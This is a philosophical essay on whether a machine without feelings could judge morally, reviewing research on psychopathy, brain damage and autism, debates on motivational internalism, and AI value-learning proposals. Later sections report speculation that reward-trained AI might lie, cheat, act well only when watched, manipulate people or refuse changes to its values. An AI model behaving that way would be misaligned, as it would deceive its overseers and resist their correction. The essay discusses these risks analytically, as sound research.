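If the question is only about judgement, Véliz's side must explain two things that Semler sets out. The first is why someone who knows that pain is bad must also have felt pain to understand why a punch is wrong. The second is how having felt some pain helps with the rest of morality, including wrongs that don't hurt, such as cheating a man who never finds out. The argument about valuing might explain both, if Véliz could show that nothing matters to a being that can't feel.

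Semler's best example of moral judgement without feeling is a zombie that has injured someone, can explain why this was wrong and offers to pay compensation. It is hard to say what this zombie fails to understand. But we imagine it by copying a human being and removing the experience, so it keeps habits of thought that may have developed only because people feel. To show that an unfeeling machine could judge morally, we would need to describe how it came to count pain as a reason other than through feeling.

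Some philosophers think zombies, beings that work exactly as we do but aren't conscious, are impossible. If they are right, a machine that reproduced all of our moral psychology would have feelings whether or not we meant to give it any. The untrained machine might still need much less to judge a punch, perhaps only a belief that pain is bad and some way for that belief to matter to it.

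## What do people with impaired emotions or empathy show?

Raising a child without emotions to test whether she learns right from wrong would be unethical, so researchers study people whose emotions or empathy seem impaired. People with psychopathy feel little guilt or sympathy. Damage to one area at the front of the brain can leave an adult with almost no compassion or shame. Autistic people often find it hard to tell what others are feeling, and psychologists long described them as lacking empathy. The untrained machine has no guilt, sympathy or shame. If people who have very little of these feelings still make normal moral judgements, the machine seems to have a better chance of thinking morally.

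### Psychopathy and the moral/conventional task

Clinicians usually diagnose psychopathy with the psychologist Robert Hare's checklist. They score each of 20 characteristics, such as superficial charm, impulsiveness and lack of remorse, from 0 to 2. If moral judgement depends on feeling, people with high total scores should be bad at it.

The classic test is the moral/conventional task, which Elliot Turiel and other developmental psychologists devised for children. The experimenter describes moral transgressions, such as hitting a classmate, and conventional ones, such as talking in class. She asks whether each act is all right, how bad it is and why, and whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it. By about the age of four, most children say that a teacher can permit talking but not hitting.

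Blair (1995), in *A cognitive developmental approach to morality*, gave this task to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British secure hospitals. The other patients drew the usual distinction between moral and conventional wrongs, but the psychopaths mostly didn't. They were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong. Blair's theory predicted this. Many social animals stop attacking when their opponent shows signs of submission, and he suggested that signs of distress have a similar effect on people. In his account, a child who feels this effect when a classmate cries comes to treat hitting differently from talking in class. Psychopaths may lack the mechanism, so they never learn the difference.

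The psychopaths, though, mistakenly said that talking in class would be wrong even with the teacher's permission. This is surprising because one might expect them to treat hitting as casually as talking. Blair noticed that they had a motive, since a man who wants to leave a secure hospital has nothing to lose by condemning everything on the list. We therefore can't tell from his answers whether he can't see the difference or is playing safe.

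Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, removed the motive to label every act a moral transgression. They told 109 prisoners, whose psychopathy scores varied widely, that exactly half the listed acts were moral transgressions, and asked them to say which. Anyone who labeled every act a moral transgression would get half the answers wrong. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict their accuracy. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

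But Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, objects that telling the prisoners how many acts belonged in each category also made the task easier. He reports that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in their answers, which makes sense if a clever prisoner can sort the acts by remembering how other people talk about them. Prisoners who scored higher on the part of the checklist that covers shallow emotions and lack of remorse did do worse. Levy thinks that this is where intelligence is no longer enough and people have to consult their own reactions.

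The untrained machine would do very well on either version because it can identify which rules people think a teacher can suspend, so a perfect score would be little evidence that it makes moral judgements. It is also doubtful that the task identifies moral rules as neatly as Turiel hoped. Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues (2007) asked people about a ship's officer who whips a drunken sailor. Many more accepted the whipping if it happened 300 years ago, when the law allowed it, so even a rule against hurting people can seem to depend on authority.

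### Do psychopaths know but not care?

Trolley problems are harder to answer from memory, because people aren't usually taught the answers. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopaths and 23 other offenders in a Dutch forensic hospital, and to 35 healthy men. Seven dilemmas involved impersonal harm, such as turning a trolley onto one man, and 14 involved personal harm, such as pushing a man off a bridge. The psychopaths differed emotionally from the other two groups. A standard stress test raised the stress hormone cortisol in both of those groups, but not significantly in the psychopaths. Yet all three groups accepted impersonal harms more readily than personal ones, and their judgments did not differ to a statistically significant degree.

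The paper's title goes further than its evidence. With only 14 psychopaths, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. In 11 of the personal dilemmas, the harm would benefit other people. The psychopaths said yes more often than the other participants in eight of these, and by 20 to 40 percentage points in four. Another problem is that Cima and colleagues asked "Would you do it?" rather than "Is it wrong?" Someone who knew that pushing the man was wrong but didn't care ought to say that he would push him. So if the psychopaths gave normal answers, either they did care or they were saying what they thought a decent person would do.

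Tassy and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked 102 students whether they would sacrifice one person to save several and whether doing so was acceptable. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would do it, but no more likely to say it was acceptable. This fits "know but don't care" better than Cima's own results do, although students with these traits differ greatly from men in a forensic hospital.

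Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 27 samples with 4,376 participants. Some participants judged sacrificial dilemmas like Cima's. Others ranked reasons for and against an act, such as stealing a drug to save a dying wife, and scored higher if they chose universal principles over self-interest. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation. The correlation may be an overestimate, since it was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones.

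This is strong evidence against the idea that psychopaths are blind to morality, but it has two weaknesses. Only about a tenth of the participants came from prisons or psychiatric hospitals, and the rest were mostly students and members of the public who had filled in questionnaires about themselves. Also, Marshall and colleagues counted utilitarian answers as a sign of a moral deficit, although people can give such answers on principle. They separately analysed studies in which people rated how much various concerns mattered to their moral judgements. In those studies, people with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm (a correlation of −0.26), which suggests that they may understand familiar considerations but weigh them differently.

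Later researchers have tried to find out what a "utilitarian" answer from a psychopath means. Someone may approve of pushing the man because five lives matter more to her than one, because the rule against killing matters little to her, or because she generally prefers acting to doing nothing. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) reviews research that estimates these three influences separately by varying what the act achieves and whether a rule requires or forbids it. Psychopathic traits go with weaker sensitivity to the rules. In one of the studies, some participants said what they personally found acceptable and others said what society would. The results suggested that psychopathic people partly misjudge what society accepts and partly have different standards of their own. (A more recent meta-analysis, *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths*, covers brain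 scans, but so few studies were available that it is only exploratory.)

Psychopaths' moral knowledge may be patchy in one area, the wrongness of frightening people. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, found that the judgments of people with psychopathic traits differed from other people's when an act would frighten someone, but hardly differed when it would injure someone. We might expect this if they rely on learned rules, because children are often told not to hit people but are rarely told which remarks are frightening.

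*Are Psychopaths Responsible?* points out that psychopaths can say that assault is wrong, but that this may be mere talk, because they are manipulative and lie a great deal. Courts in many places ask whether a defendant could appreciate that his act was wrong, which requires more than knowing that others forbid it.

### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex lies low behind the forehead, near the middle. Neurologists have studied people who suffered damage to it as adults, usually from a burst blood vessel or the removal of a tumour. These patients are less likely than psychopaths to be lying to get out of hospital, and most had ordinary feelings until the damage occurred.

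In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested six such patients. All six had normal or near-normal intelligence and knew social and moral rules well. But they did not show the usual slight increase in sweating when they looked at disturbing pictures, and a clinician rated five of them as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt. The researchers compared them with 12 healthy people and with 12 patients whose damage was elsewhere in the brain. Everyone answered questions of the form "Would you … in order to …?" about 50 scenarios.

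| Kind of scenario | Number | Example | Did the six patients answer differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not moral | 18 | A practical choice | No |
| Impersonal moral | 11 | Turning a runaway boxcar towards one person and away from five | No |
| Personal moral, low conflict | 8 | Abandoning your baby because caring for it is a burden | No, they always refused |
| Personal moral, high conflict | 13 | Smothering your baby to save a number of people | Yes, they agreed more often |

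In the high-conflict scenarios, the patients' odds of saying yes (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no) were 4.7 times those of the healthy participants and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged patients. The difference appeared in all 13 scenarios, so it is less likely to be the result of one or two odd stories. According to *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, several later studies found the same difference. In one, the patients' skin also responded less than usual when they thought about harming somebody in person.

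Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients fell back on explicit rules. The rule against harming people and the rule to save as many as possible both forbid abandoning your baby to get some sleep. When the rules conflict, as when smothering a baby would save more lives, most people feel horror at the thought of smothering it, and this determines their answer. The patients felt little horror, so they gave more weight to the number of lives.

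Damage to the hippocampus, an area important for memory and for imagining scenes, can have the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016), patients with this damage were less likely than healthy people to approve of sacrificing one person, and their skin showed more emotional arousal. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that emotion influences people's verdicts on this kind of dilemma.

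Koenigs and colleagues say that their findings support "a necessary role for emotion", but only in a few hard cases. In every other kind of scenario, six patients with very little guilt or compassion gave the same answers as everyone else. Their answers in the hard cases were unusual, but many utilitarians would defend them, so they don't show that the patients judged badly or failed to judge. The patients also still had some emotions. Koenigs had found in earlier work that such patients turn down an unfair share of money more often than other people do, apparently out of anger.

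### Roskies's patients and motivation

Outside the laboratory, these patients often lose jobs, lend money to crooks and neglect their families, although they can explain why they shouldn't. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio described one of them, known as EVR, who had been a successful accountant before surgeons removed a tumour. He did at least as well as healthy people on tests of social and moral reasoning. After listing many sensible responses to a difficult situation, he remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do.

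Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, uses such patients to argue against motivational internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgement always motivates the person who makes it, at least somewhat. She thinks the patients judge correctly what they ought to do but aren't motivated to do it. An internalist could reply that moral judgements motivate people as long as their minds are working properly, and that these patients' minds aren't. Roskies argues that if internalists add enough qualifications of this kind, their view becomes too weak to be interesting, and if they don't, the patients are counterexamples to it.

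The philosopher Michael Cholbi denied that patients with ventromedial frontal damage have moral beliefs. On his view, they say "I ought to visit my mother" without believing it. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, answers that Cholbi can't explain how they behave unless he grants them moral beliefs. Her argument seems stronger to me. If a man has believed for forty years that theft is wrong, and after an operation to remove a brain tumour he still says so and gives the same reasons, it would be strange to insist that he no longer believes it.

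Kennett and Fine (2008), in *Internalism and the evidence from psychopaths and "acquired sociopaths"*, give a better reply. Most of the evidence comes from questions about imaginary people and situations, whereas internalism is mainly about what someone thinks she herself ought to do here and now. EVR could say what one might do in a story, but perhaps he never concluded "I ought to do this" in his own life. If so, he never made a judgement of the relevant kind that failed to motivate him.

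Roskies's argument requires patients whose moral judgements don't motivate them at all, but this is also hard to show. We know only that the patients often fail to do what they say they should. Their lack of sweating is evidence of a weak emotional response to a picture, but people can be slightly inclined to keep a promise without sweating. The patients also manage their own money as badly as they treat their families, so they may have a general difficulty in turning any decision into action.

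### Kennett on autism

For people who think that morality depends on empathy, autism has been an awkward case. Kennett (2002), in *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, argues as follows:

- The usual explanation of why psychopaths are amoral is that they lack empathy.
- Autistic people also lack empathy, perhaps more conspicuously.
- Yet many autistic people are deeply concerned to do the right thing.
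- Therefore a lack of empathy can't be what makes psychopaths amoral.

*Psychopathy, Mindreading, and Moral Responsibility* (2010) quotes Kennett's description of some autistic people as "conscientious, though often clumsy, moral agents". Suppose an autistic man doesn't notice that his joke has upset a colleague. When somebody tells him, he is dismayed, apologizes, and makes it a rule to ask before joking about her work. Kennett thinks that a concern to act on good reasons motivates such a person, and that psychopaths lack this concern. She takes autism to support Kant's account of moral agency over Hume's.

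If she is right, this is encouraging for the untrained machine, which also has to infer what most people grasp at once. But most psychologists would now question her second premise, because "empathy" covers at least two abilities, working out what someone feels and being affected by it. Alice Jones and colleagues (2010) compared 96 boys and found that those with psychopathic tendencies could tell what other people were thinking but cared little about their distress. The autistic boys had trouble working out what people were thinking, but were about as concerned as other boys when they knew someone was upset.

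Moral judgement experiments fit this pattern. In 1996 Blair gave his moral/conventional task to autistic children, including some who failed tests of whether they understood false beliefs, and they drew the distinction that the psychopaths he tested had missed. Autistic adults do sometimes judge differently when a verdict depends on what someone believed. Joseph Moran and colleagues (2011) gave them stories like the one about Grace, who poisons her friend with powder she thinks is sugar, and found that they were less willing than other adults to excuse her.

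Even autistic people's difficulty with reading minds may be partly mutual. The autistic sociologist Damian Milton pointed out in 2012 that non-autistic people are often bad at understanding autistic people, though nobody calls this a disorder. *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) criticizes philosophers who question autistic people's moral agency because of their supposed lack of empathy. One of them, Deborah Barnbaum, placed autistic people outside the moral community. That view is hard to take seriously, because autistic people worry a good deal about treating others fairly.

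The correction weakens Kennett's argument, because people who are upset by someone else's distress are not examples of morality without sympathy. They are better evidence that a person can be a good moral judge even if they work out what others are thinking slowly and with effort. Hume's supporters can even cite the comparison in their favor, since the people who care less about others' distress are the ones who behave badly. Kennett could still say that wanting to do right is different from feeling sympathy, as in Kant's story of the sorrowful man who helps from duty. Evidence from autistic people can't settle whether the desire to do right is enough without sympathy, because most of them seem to have both.

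The machine resembles the psychopath more than the autistic person, since it predicts people well and feels nothing for them. However, psychopaths also want money, excitement and control over others, which gives them reasons to ignore what they know. The untrained machine has no desires yet, so we can't infer from psychopaths' behaviour how a machine with neither sympathy nor such desires would behave.

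### When the damage comes early

Everyone in these experiments had a human childhood. EVR had parents, teachers and several decades of normal emotional life before his operation, and he may have used his feelings to learn moral distinctions that he could later apply without them. Evidence from adult patients therefore bears mainly on whether people can keep their morality after their feelings fade, whereas an untrained machine would have to acquire morality.

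People who suffered damage to the same part of the brain in early childhood are a closer comparison for a machine. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and colleagues described two of them. A car had run over one at 15 months, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other at three months. Both grew up in stable homes, with siblings who turned out well. As adults they stole, lied and neglected their own children, and showed no remorse. Patients injured as adults often behave badly too, but these two also did poorly on tests of moral reasoning. When faced with a dilemma, they mostly considered whether they would get into trouble. They seem never to have learned what EVR still remembered about right and wrong.

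Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) found something similar in a larger group. Patients with early damage were more likely than other people to approve of breaking a rule or hurting someone for their own benefit, while patients with adult damage rejected such acts as firmly as other people did. *The neurobiology of moral sense* adds that when damage occurs before age 16, repeated attempts to correct the person's behaviour may fail. Young offenders with psychopathic traits also show a wider range of unusual moral attitudes than adult psychopaths. SPSP's *Do juvenile offenders have different morals* suggests that moral reasoning may mature late in such people, or that they may simply get better at giving acceptable answers.

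This is the best evidence that feelings help people acquire a morality, and it fits Blair's theory about children and crying. But besides reducing sympathy, the early injuries left the two patients in the 1999 study with trouble learning from punishment and little concern for the future consequences of their choices, even when only their own interests were at stake. A child who can't learn from being burned may fail to learn morality for the same reason. The untrained machine doesn't have this trouble learning, but it lacks the experiences that help a human child recognize which lessons matter. No patient has ever been comparable, with a normal ability to learn but no feelings from birth.

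## Must a machine care about anything in order to judge morally?

Psychopaths and patients with frontal damage can often say what is right and then ignore it. But all of them still want something, such as money or release from hospital. Suppose we give an untrained machine the belief that other people's pain is a reason against causing it, and nothing else. It works out that a punch was wrong and can explain why, but it has no preference about whether anyone is punched again. Some philosophers would say that it has made a moral judgement, and others that it has only produced a very good report of what is right and wrong.

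### Knowing, believing and valuing

An accountant who audits a village choir's books can know that its members value it, because they turn up every week. She may also believe that the choir is valuable, meaning that the village is better for having it, and still not value it herself. If the choir folded, she would agree it was a pity and go back to work. A tenor who had sung in it for twenty years would be upset, would think he had good reason to be, and would spend his Saturday looking for a new conductor.

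Samuel Scheffler's essay *Valuing* (2010) gives an account that fits the tenor well. According to Scheffler, someone who values a thing for its own sake meets four conditions:

- He believes that it is good or worthwhile.
- He is emotionally vulnerable to what happens to it, so that he may feel hope, anxiety or grief about it.
- He tends to experience these emotions as appropriate.
- He tends to treat facts about it as reasons for action when he decides what to do.

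The untrained machine could meet the first condition if we gave it the belief, but it would fail the two conditions about emotions, at least if emotions have to be felt. The condition about belief is open to dispute, because a man may treasure a chipped mug while admitting that it is worthless. If he values the mug without believing it valuable, and the accountant believes the choir valuable without valuing it, then each state can occur without the other. Giving the machine more moral beliefs would not, by itself, make it value anything.

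On a thinner account, which leaves out the emotions and the belief, to value something is to give it a stable weight in one's choices. The tenor values the choir because he gives up his Saturday for it, would do so again next month, and wouldn't drop it for a small bribe. Feelings may be how humans keep that weight stable, and a machine might do it some other way. Addiction is a problem for this account. An addict gives his drug enormous weight for years, but if he hates wanting it, we would hardly say he values it. David Lewis proposed in 1989 that to value something is to want to want it, which excludes the addict's craving without mentioning feelings.

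The reason something has weight also matters. Tenen, writing in *The Journal of Ethics*, contrasts valuing a thing for its own sake with valuing it for the sake of other things. The tenor values the bus because it takes him to rehearsals, and he would stop caring about it if he bought a car. A machine that protected people only because its owner rewarded it for doing so would value them in the same way.

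### The amoralist

Externalists, who reject motivational internalism, often describe an amoralist who agrees that stealing from his aunt would be wrong and gives excellent reasons why, but has no inclination to refrain. In *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), David Brink argued that we can make sense of such a person, so internalism must be false. R. M. Hare had suggested an internalist answer decades earlier, that amoralists use "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong.

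Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), explained why the dispute is so hard to end. Each of these claims is plausible:

- Moral judgements are beliefs.
- Anyone who makes a moral judgement has some motivation to act on it.
- Motivation requires a desire, and having a belief never guarantees having a particular desire.

These claims can't all be true, because the first two imply that some beliefs do guarantee a desire. Which claim we give up determines what we should say about a machine that gives perfect moral verdicts and acts on none of them.

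Sentimentalists such as Ayer deny that moral judgements are beliefs, and for them the machine has made no moral judgement, however accurate its outputs are. Externalists deny that moral judgements must motivate, and say that the machine judges perfectly well without caring. Some rationalists think that a moral belief can produce a desire by itself. On their view, a machine that believed the punch was wrong would become inclined not to punch, and if it never did, we should doubt that it had the belief.

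Smith's own version of internalism is less strict. He holds that someone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. This works well for a man who knows that he should visit his mother but stays on the sofa, since he usually acts on his conclusions and this time has failed to. It is harder to apply to the machine, which was never given a will and has never acted on any conclusion, so its lack of motivation isn't the same kind of failure.

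*The Challenge of Communal Internalism* (Jon Tresan, 2009) discusses a weaker view, on which moral judgements must motivate people in a community generally but need not motivate everyone who makes them. Similarly, a banknote that a hermit will never spend is still money because other people accept it. The machine's verdicts could count as moral judgements because it uses the word "wrong" as we do and most of us are somewhat motivated to avoid wrongdoing. But on this view, a planet inhabited only by such machines would have no moral judgements.

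Externalists have to explain why people's motivation usually changes when their moral opinions do. If a woman decides after an argument that she has been voting for the wrong party, she will probably vote differently. The obvious explanation is that she has a standing desire to do whatever is right. Smith objects that this gives good people an odd motive. He thinks a good person helps a man on the ground because his jaw is broken, and that helping only because it is right makes a fetish of rightness.

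This is a reasonable complaint about friends and parents, but a desire to do whatever is right would help a machine correct itself. A machine with that desire would change its conduct whenever it found a mistake in its moral beliefs, while one that gave weight only to broken jaws would go on doing so whatever it learned about ethics. The machine that wanted to do right would also resemble the conscientious autistic people whom Kennett admired. Neither machine would be motivated by its moral verdicts alone. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* repeats an old slogan about this, in which a genie understands a wish but doesn't care what the person wanted.

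### A delivery robot and a missed train

A small example shows what a weight does and what knowledge can't do. A delivery robot can take a footpath or a road. The footpath is faster, so it is worth 10 to the robot, and the road is worth 6. But on the footpath the robot will block a woman in a wheelchair, who will miss her train. Like an agent in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model, the robot gives the other person's welfare a weight, w, and it chooses the route with the higher score:

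score = payoff to the robot + w × payoff to the woman.

If catching the train is worth 8 to her, the footpath scores 10 and the road scores 6 + 8w, so the robot takes the road only if w is more than 0.5.

The robot can find out more about her. There may be another train in ten minutes, this may be the last train home, or she may be on her way to hospital. The table gives the road's score in each case, and the footpath always scores 10.

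| Weight on the woman (w) | Another train soon (worth 5 to her) | Last train home (worth 8) | Going to hospital (worth 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 7.25 | 8 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 9 | 10.8 | 18 |
| 1 | 11 | 14 | 26 |

Each extra point at stake for her adds w to the score. If w is 0.25, the robot moves onto the road when it learns about the hospital. If w is 0, what is at stake for her adds nothing to the score, so the robot wouldn't change course even if it read her diary and medical records.

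The robot would still change its behaviour if it learned that she owned the delivery company and would punish it for blocking her. The footpath might then be worth only 5 to it, and it would take the road with w still at 0. Anyone watching would think it considerate, but we could test this by having her sell the company and seeing whether the robot still took the road. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest essentially this test for whether a system acts from principles of justice or merely conforms to them. They would put an AI system in simulated situations, some where unfairness is rewarded and some where it isn't, and see whether it behaves the same way in both. They admit that a clever system might realize it was being tested.

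People do sometimes seem to start caring because they have learned something, as when someone reads a newspaper report about a famine and gives money. The donor may have been like the robot with a weight of 0.25, which gave the woman some weight all along but did nothing until it learned a serious enough fact. Or the report may have made the donor feel sympathy, which raised the weight given to the famine's victims. In that case, a machine without that response could read the same report and still give the victims a weight of 0.

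A rationalist could reply that the machine might work out what its weight *ought* to be. But even if it became convinced, perhaps by Nagel's argument, that the woman matters as much as anyone else, it would still need a disposition to adjust its weights to fit such conclusions. Yudkowsky's mind that believed in "fuzzle" lacked this kind of disposition. If somebody built it in, the machine could work out the weight for itself.

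Suppose a designer types in w = 0.6. The weight's origin doesn't show that only the designer cares about people in wheelchairs, because none of us chose our first concerns either. A mother's love for her newborn owes a good deal to hormones, and she still loves it. A better reason to doubt that the robot cares is that the weight affects so little of what it does. The robot multiplies one number by another when it reaches a fork, and somebody else has specified which number represents the woman. If the weight also led the robot to look out for wheelchairs, check the train times and plan a different route for tomorrow, it would be much more natural to say that the robot cared.

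In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) proposes three conditions for an emotional state to be an agent's own, and not just something that happens inside a system. The agent must have a body to regulate, so that good and bad states have stakes for it. It must last long enough for its emotional episodes to form a history, and it must have a model of itself that connects this history with lasting values. If a company wiped a robot's memory every night, the robot would fail the second condition.

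These are conditions for having an emotional character, good or bad. Zare accepts that a system could meet them all and organize itself around indefensible goals. The condition about bodies also seems too strict for concern about other people. A dying man can care how his grandchildren will do after his death, when his body will have nothing at stake. Zare could answer that the man learned to care while he still had something to lose, but then bodies would matter for how people come to care, and machines might come to care in another way.

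### Haas's moral gridworlds

According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help*, Julia Haas, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues that minds reason, feel and also attach value to things. She thinks we have overlooked this third function because we divide the mind into the first two. Evidence from cognitive science suggests that valuing affects even where we look. We can attach value to concrete things like food and fire, and to abstract ones like equality. If morality is built on this capacity, a machine could have the foundation for it without having feelings.

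Haas's model for such a machine comes from reinforcement learning. In 2020 she proposed building moral gridworlds, in which a program would learn to value and respond to moral considerations. A gridworld is a simple simulated environment, often just a few squares, in which a program tries out actions and receives numerical rewards. In her main example, the program has to trade off making money against dealing fairly, as people do in an experiment called the Ultimatum Game.

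In that game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. People often refuse stingy offers, even though a small amount is better than nothing. Suppose there is £10 to split, and people accept an offer of £1 one time in five and an offer of £4 nine times in ten. A proposer who offers £1 makes 9 × 0.2 = £1.80 on average, and one who offers £4 makes 6 × 0.9 = £5.40. So a proposer who cares only about money will learn to make decent offers.

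It is hard to infer caring from fair behaviour. *Cognitive Models as Simulators* (2022) describes programs that learned about fairness by playing against a simulated responder who could refuse their offers. The programs learned to adapt their behaviour rationally, but we would expect the same of a program that valued only money and had discovered that people turn down bad offers. We could test for the difference by taking away the responder's right to refuse. A program that valued only money would then keep all of it, while one that gave some weight to fairness itself would still share.

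In *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, Haas presents the fairness gridworld as a step towards machines that could pass the test, which compares a machine's moral answers with a person's. As with the Andersons' test, passing would be evidence of performance. The money-loving proposer might pass as long as people could refuse its offers.

If Haas is right about minds, a machine without rewards would have nothing from which moral thinking could develop. It could have every fact about the punch and no more reason to attend to it than to the lamp post. A machine rewarded only for profit would attend to people as customers. But "value" in reinforcement learning is a technical term for the total reward a program expects from a given state onwards. In this sense, a robot vacuum cleaner might attach value to its charging dock. Haas has good grounds for saying that minds constantly evaluate things, but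 it takes a further argument to show that enough evaluation of this kind amounts to what the tenor feels about his choir.

### Byrnes on sympathy and approval

Haas leaves open what the rewards should be. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has tried to work out which rewards make people care about each other. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides the brain into two systems. One, which includes the cortex, learns nearly everything from scratch. The other, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains drives that our genes specify, such as hunger and the dislike of pain.

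An innate drive to care about a friend's pain faces an obvious obstacle. Since the cortex learns its concepts from scratch, the genes can't know in advance which pattern of brain activity will come to mean "my friend is in pain". Byrnes suggests that the brain gets round this in four steps:

1. The innate system detects simple signs of another person, such as a face or a voice, and sends a signal.
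2. The brain learns which thoughts tend to accompany the signal, so that merely thinking about someone can set it off. In the same way, someone who dislikes spiders shudders on hearing that there is one behind her.
3. The signal briefly turns attention away from the sensations of one's own body.
4. If the cortex represents a feeling at that moment, the innate system treats it as the other person's feeling and responds with a reward or a punishment.

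The response depends on whether the other person seems to be a friend or an enemy and whether they are thinking about us. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes names the four resulting kinds of reward.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about us |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: we want her to be happy | Approval: we want her to think well of us |
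| Enemy | Schadenfreude: we want him to suffer | Provocation: we want to pick a fight |

Byrnes is confident that the brain has innate drives and learned predictors like these, but he calls his accounts of particular social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". His predictions about machines therefore depend on a theory that nobody has yet confirmed in the brain.

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, Byrnes expects a machine that learns from rewards and has neither sympathy nor approval to lie and cheat whenever that gets it more of what it wants. Training it to be kind would not help for long, because he thinks a learned desire lasts only while it goes on predicting reward. If we rewarded the machine for helping people up and then stopped, it would soon stop helping. Rewarding it whenever we saw it obey a rule wouldn't work either, he argues, because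 it would only learn to want us to notice it obeying.

A machine with only one of the two drives, sympathy or approval, would also cause trouble. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes argues that a very powerful machine with sympathy alone might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, since it would want people to feel pleasure and wouldn't care what they thought of the method. In people, the drive for approval restrains this, because we take pride in being someone our friends could respect. But a machine with approval alone might find it easier to brainwash people into admiring it than to earn their admiration. Byrnes is unsure how serious this danger is, since people also take pride in things that nobody will ever find out about, and a religious person may want to please Jesus, whom she can't manipulate.

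Sympathy can also make us avoid people who are suffering, as when someone crosses the street to avoid a beggar. Their suffering is unpleasant to us, and we can stop the unpleasantness by helping or by looking away. So a drive that makes a machine care about the man with the broken jaw might also give it a reason not to look at him.

Most of these predictions are about conduct, but Byrnes also makes a claim about judgement. He thinks people endorse a principle such as "we should prevent suffering" because it appeals to them, and that sympathy and approval are probably the main reasons it appeals. On this account, a machine without social drives could check whether a principle was consistent and predict who would accept it, but would not find the principle appealing. Like Hare's amoralist, it would know only what other people call wrong.

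The evidence about psychopathy supports the prediction about conduct better than the claim about judgement. In a discussion of his six reasons, Byrnes agrees that sociopaths have very weak approval and sympathy rewards. Yet in the studies that Marshall and colleagues pooled, psychopathic traits made very little difference to people's moral judgements. If moral reasoning depended mostly on these rewards, we would expect a bigger difference. Byrnes could reply that psychopaths have learned the usual answers from everyone else. That is possible, but it would mean that people with little sympathy of their own can judge much as others do by relying on other people's sympathy.

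The two drives also leave open what a machine would come to think is right. One reader of *Social drives 2* objected that a wish for approval can keep people enforcing a norm that already exists but can't explain how they began. Byrnes took the objection seriously and suggested that norms start for other reasons, and that people later keep them up out of a wish for approval. The moral views of a machine that wanted approval would therefore depend heavily on whose approval it wanted. Byrnes doesn't think we should simply copy human drives into machines, which won't grow up in human bodies or at human speed.

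Byrnes also casts doubt on Lewis's idea that valuing is wanting to want. Suppose somebody offers to change the delivery robot's weight from 0.6 to 0 on the evening of the last train. The robot can predict that it would then take the footpath, which scores 10 against the road's 10.8 by its present weight. So it refuses, and in that sense it wants to go on wanting the woman to catch her train. But a robot that wanted to collect bottle tops would refuse to have that want removed for the same reason. Byrnes thinks that humans' wishes about their own wishes mostly come instead from imagining what the people they admire would think of them. If so, the addict who hates his craving has a kind of conflict neither robot could have.

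### A good of one's own

Véliz argued that a being that can't feel can't value anything. Neither Haas nor Byrnes really answers her, because both describe what valuing does without addressing whether it has to be felt. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar try to answer this kind of argument by asking whether a system that feels nothing could have what Rawls called a conception of the good, a view of what is worthwhile in its own life.

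They divide this capacity into parts. To form and revise a conception of the good, a system would need a stable description of its values, goals and attachments, and the ability to amend it. To pursue the conception, it would need to let that description guide it reliably in many circumstances. None of this obviously requires feeling. They give the example of an artist who devotes herself to her work and doesn't count her own happiness as part of what would make her life go well. Rawls would have to accept that she has a conception of the good, although it isn't about how she feels.

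Howells-Whitaker and Lazar treat concern for others in the same way. Rawls says our attachments include affection and devotion, but they think the important thing is that other people's flourishing counts in our decisions. This is the thin account of valuing again, with the requirement that this flourishing count robustly and for its own sake.

The obvious objection is that nothing can be good or bad for such a system. A spreadsheet may show a profit or a loss, but neither is good or bad for the spreadsheet. On this view, the machine's "conception of the good" is just a document, because nothing can matter to a machine for which nothing goes well or badly.

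Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that this assumes a disputed theory of welfare. Hedonists think only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go better or worse. Others think a life goes well when the person gets what she wants, or when it contains things like knowledge and achievement. A machine might want to learn as much as it can or to help the needy, and it could succeed or fail. They add that a liberal state should not settle which theory is true before deciding who counts as a citizen.

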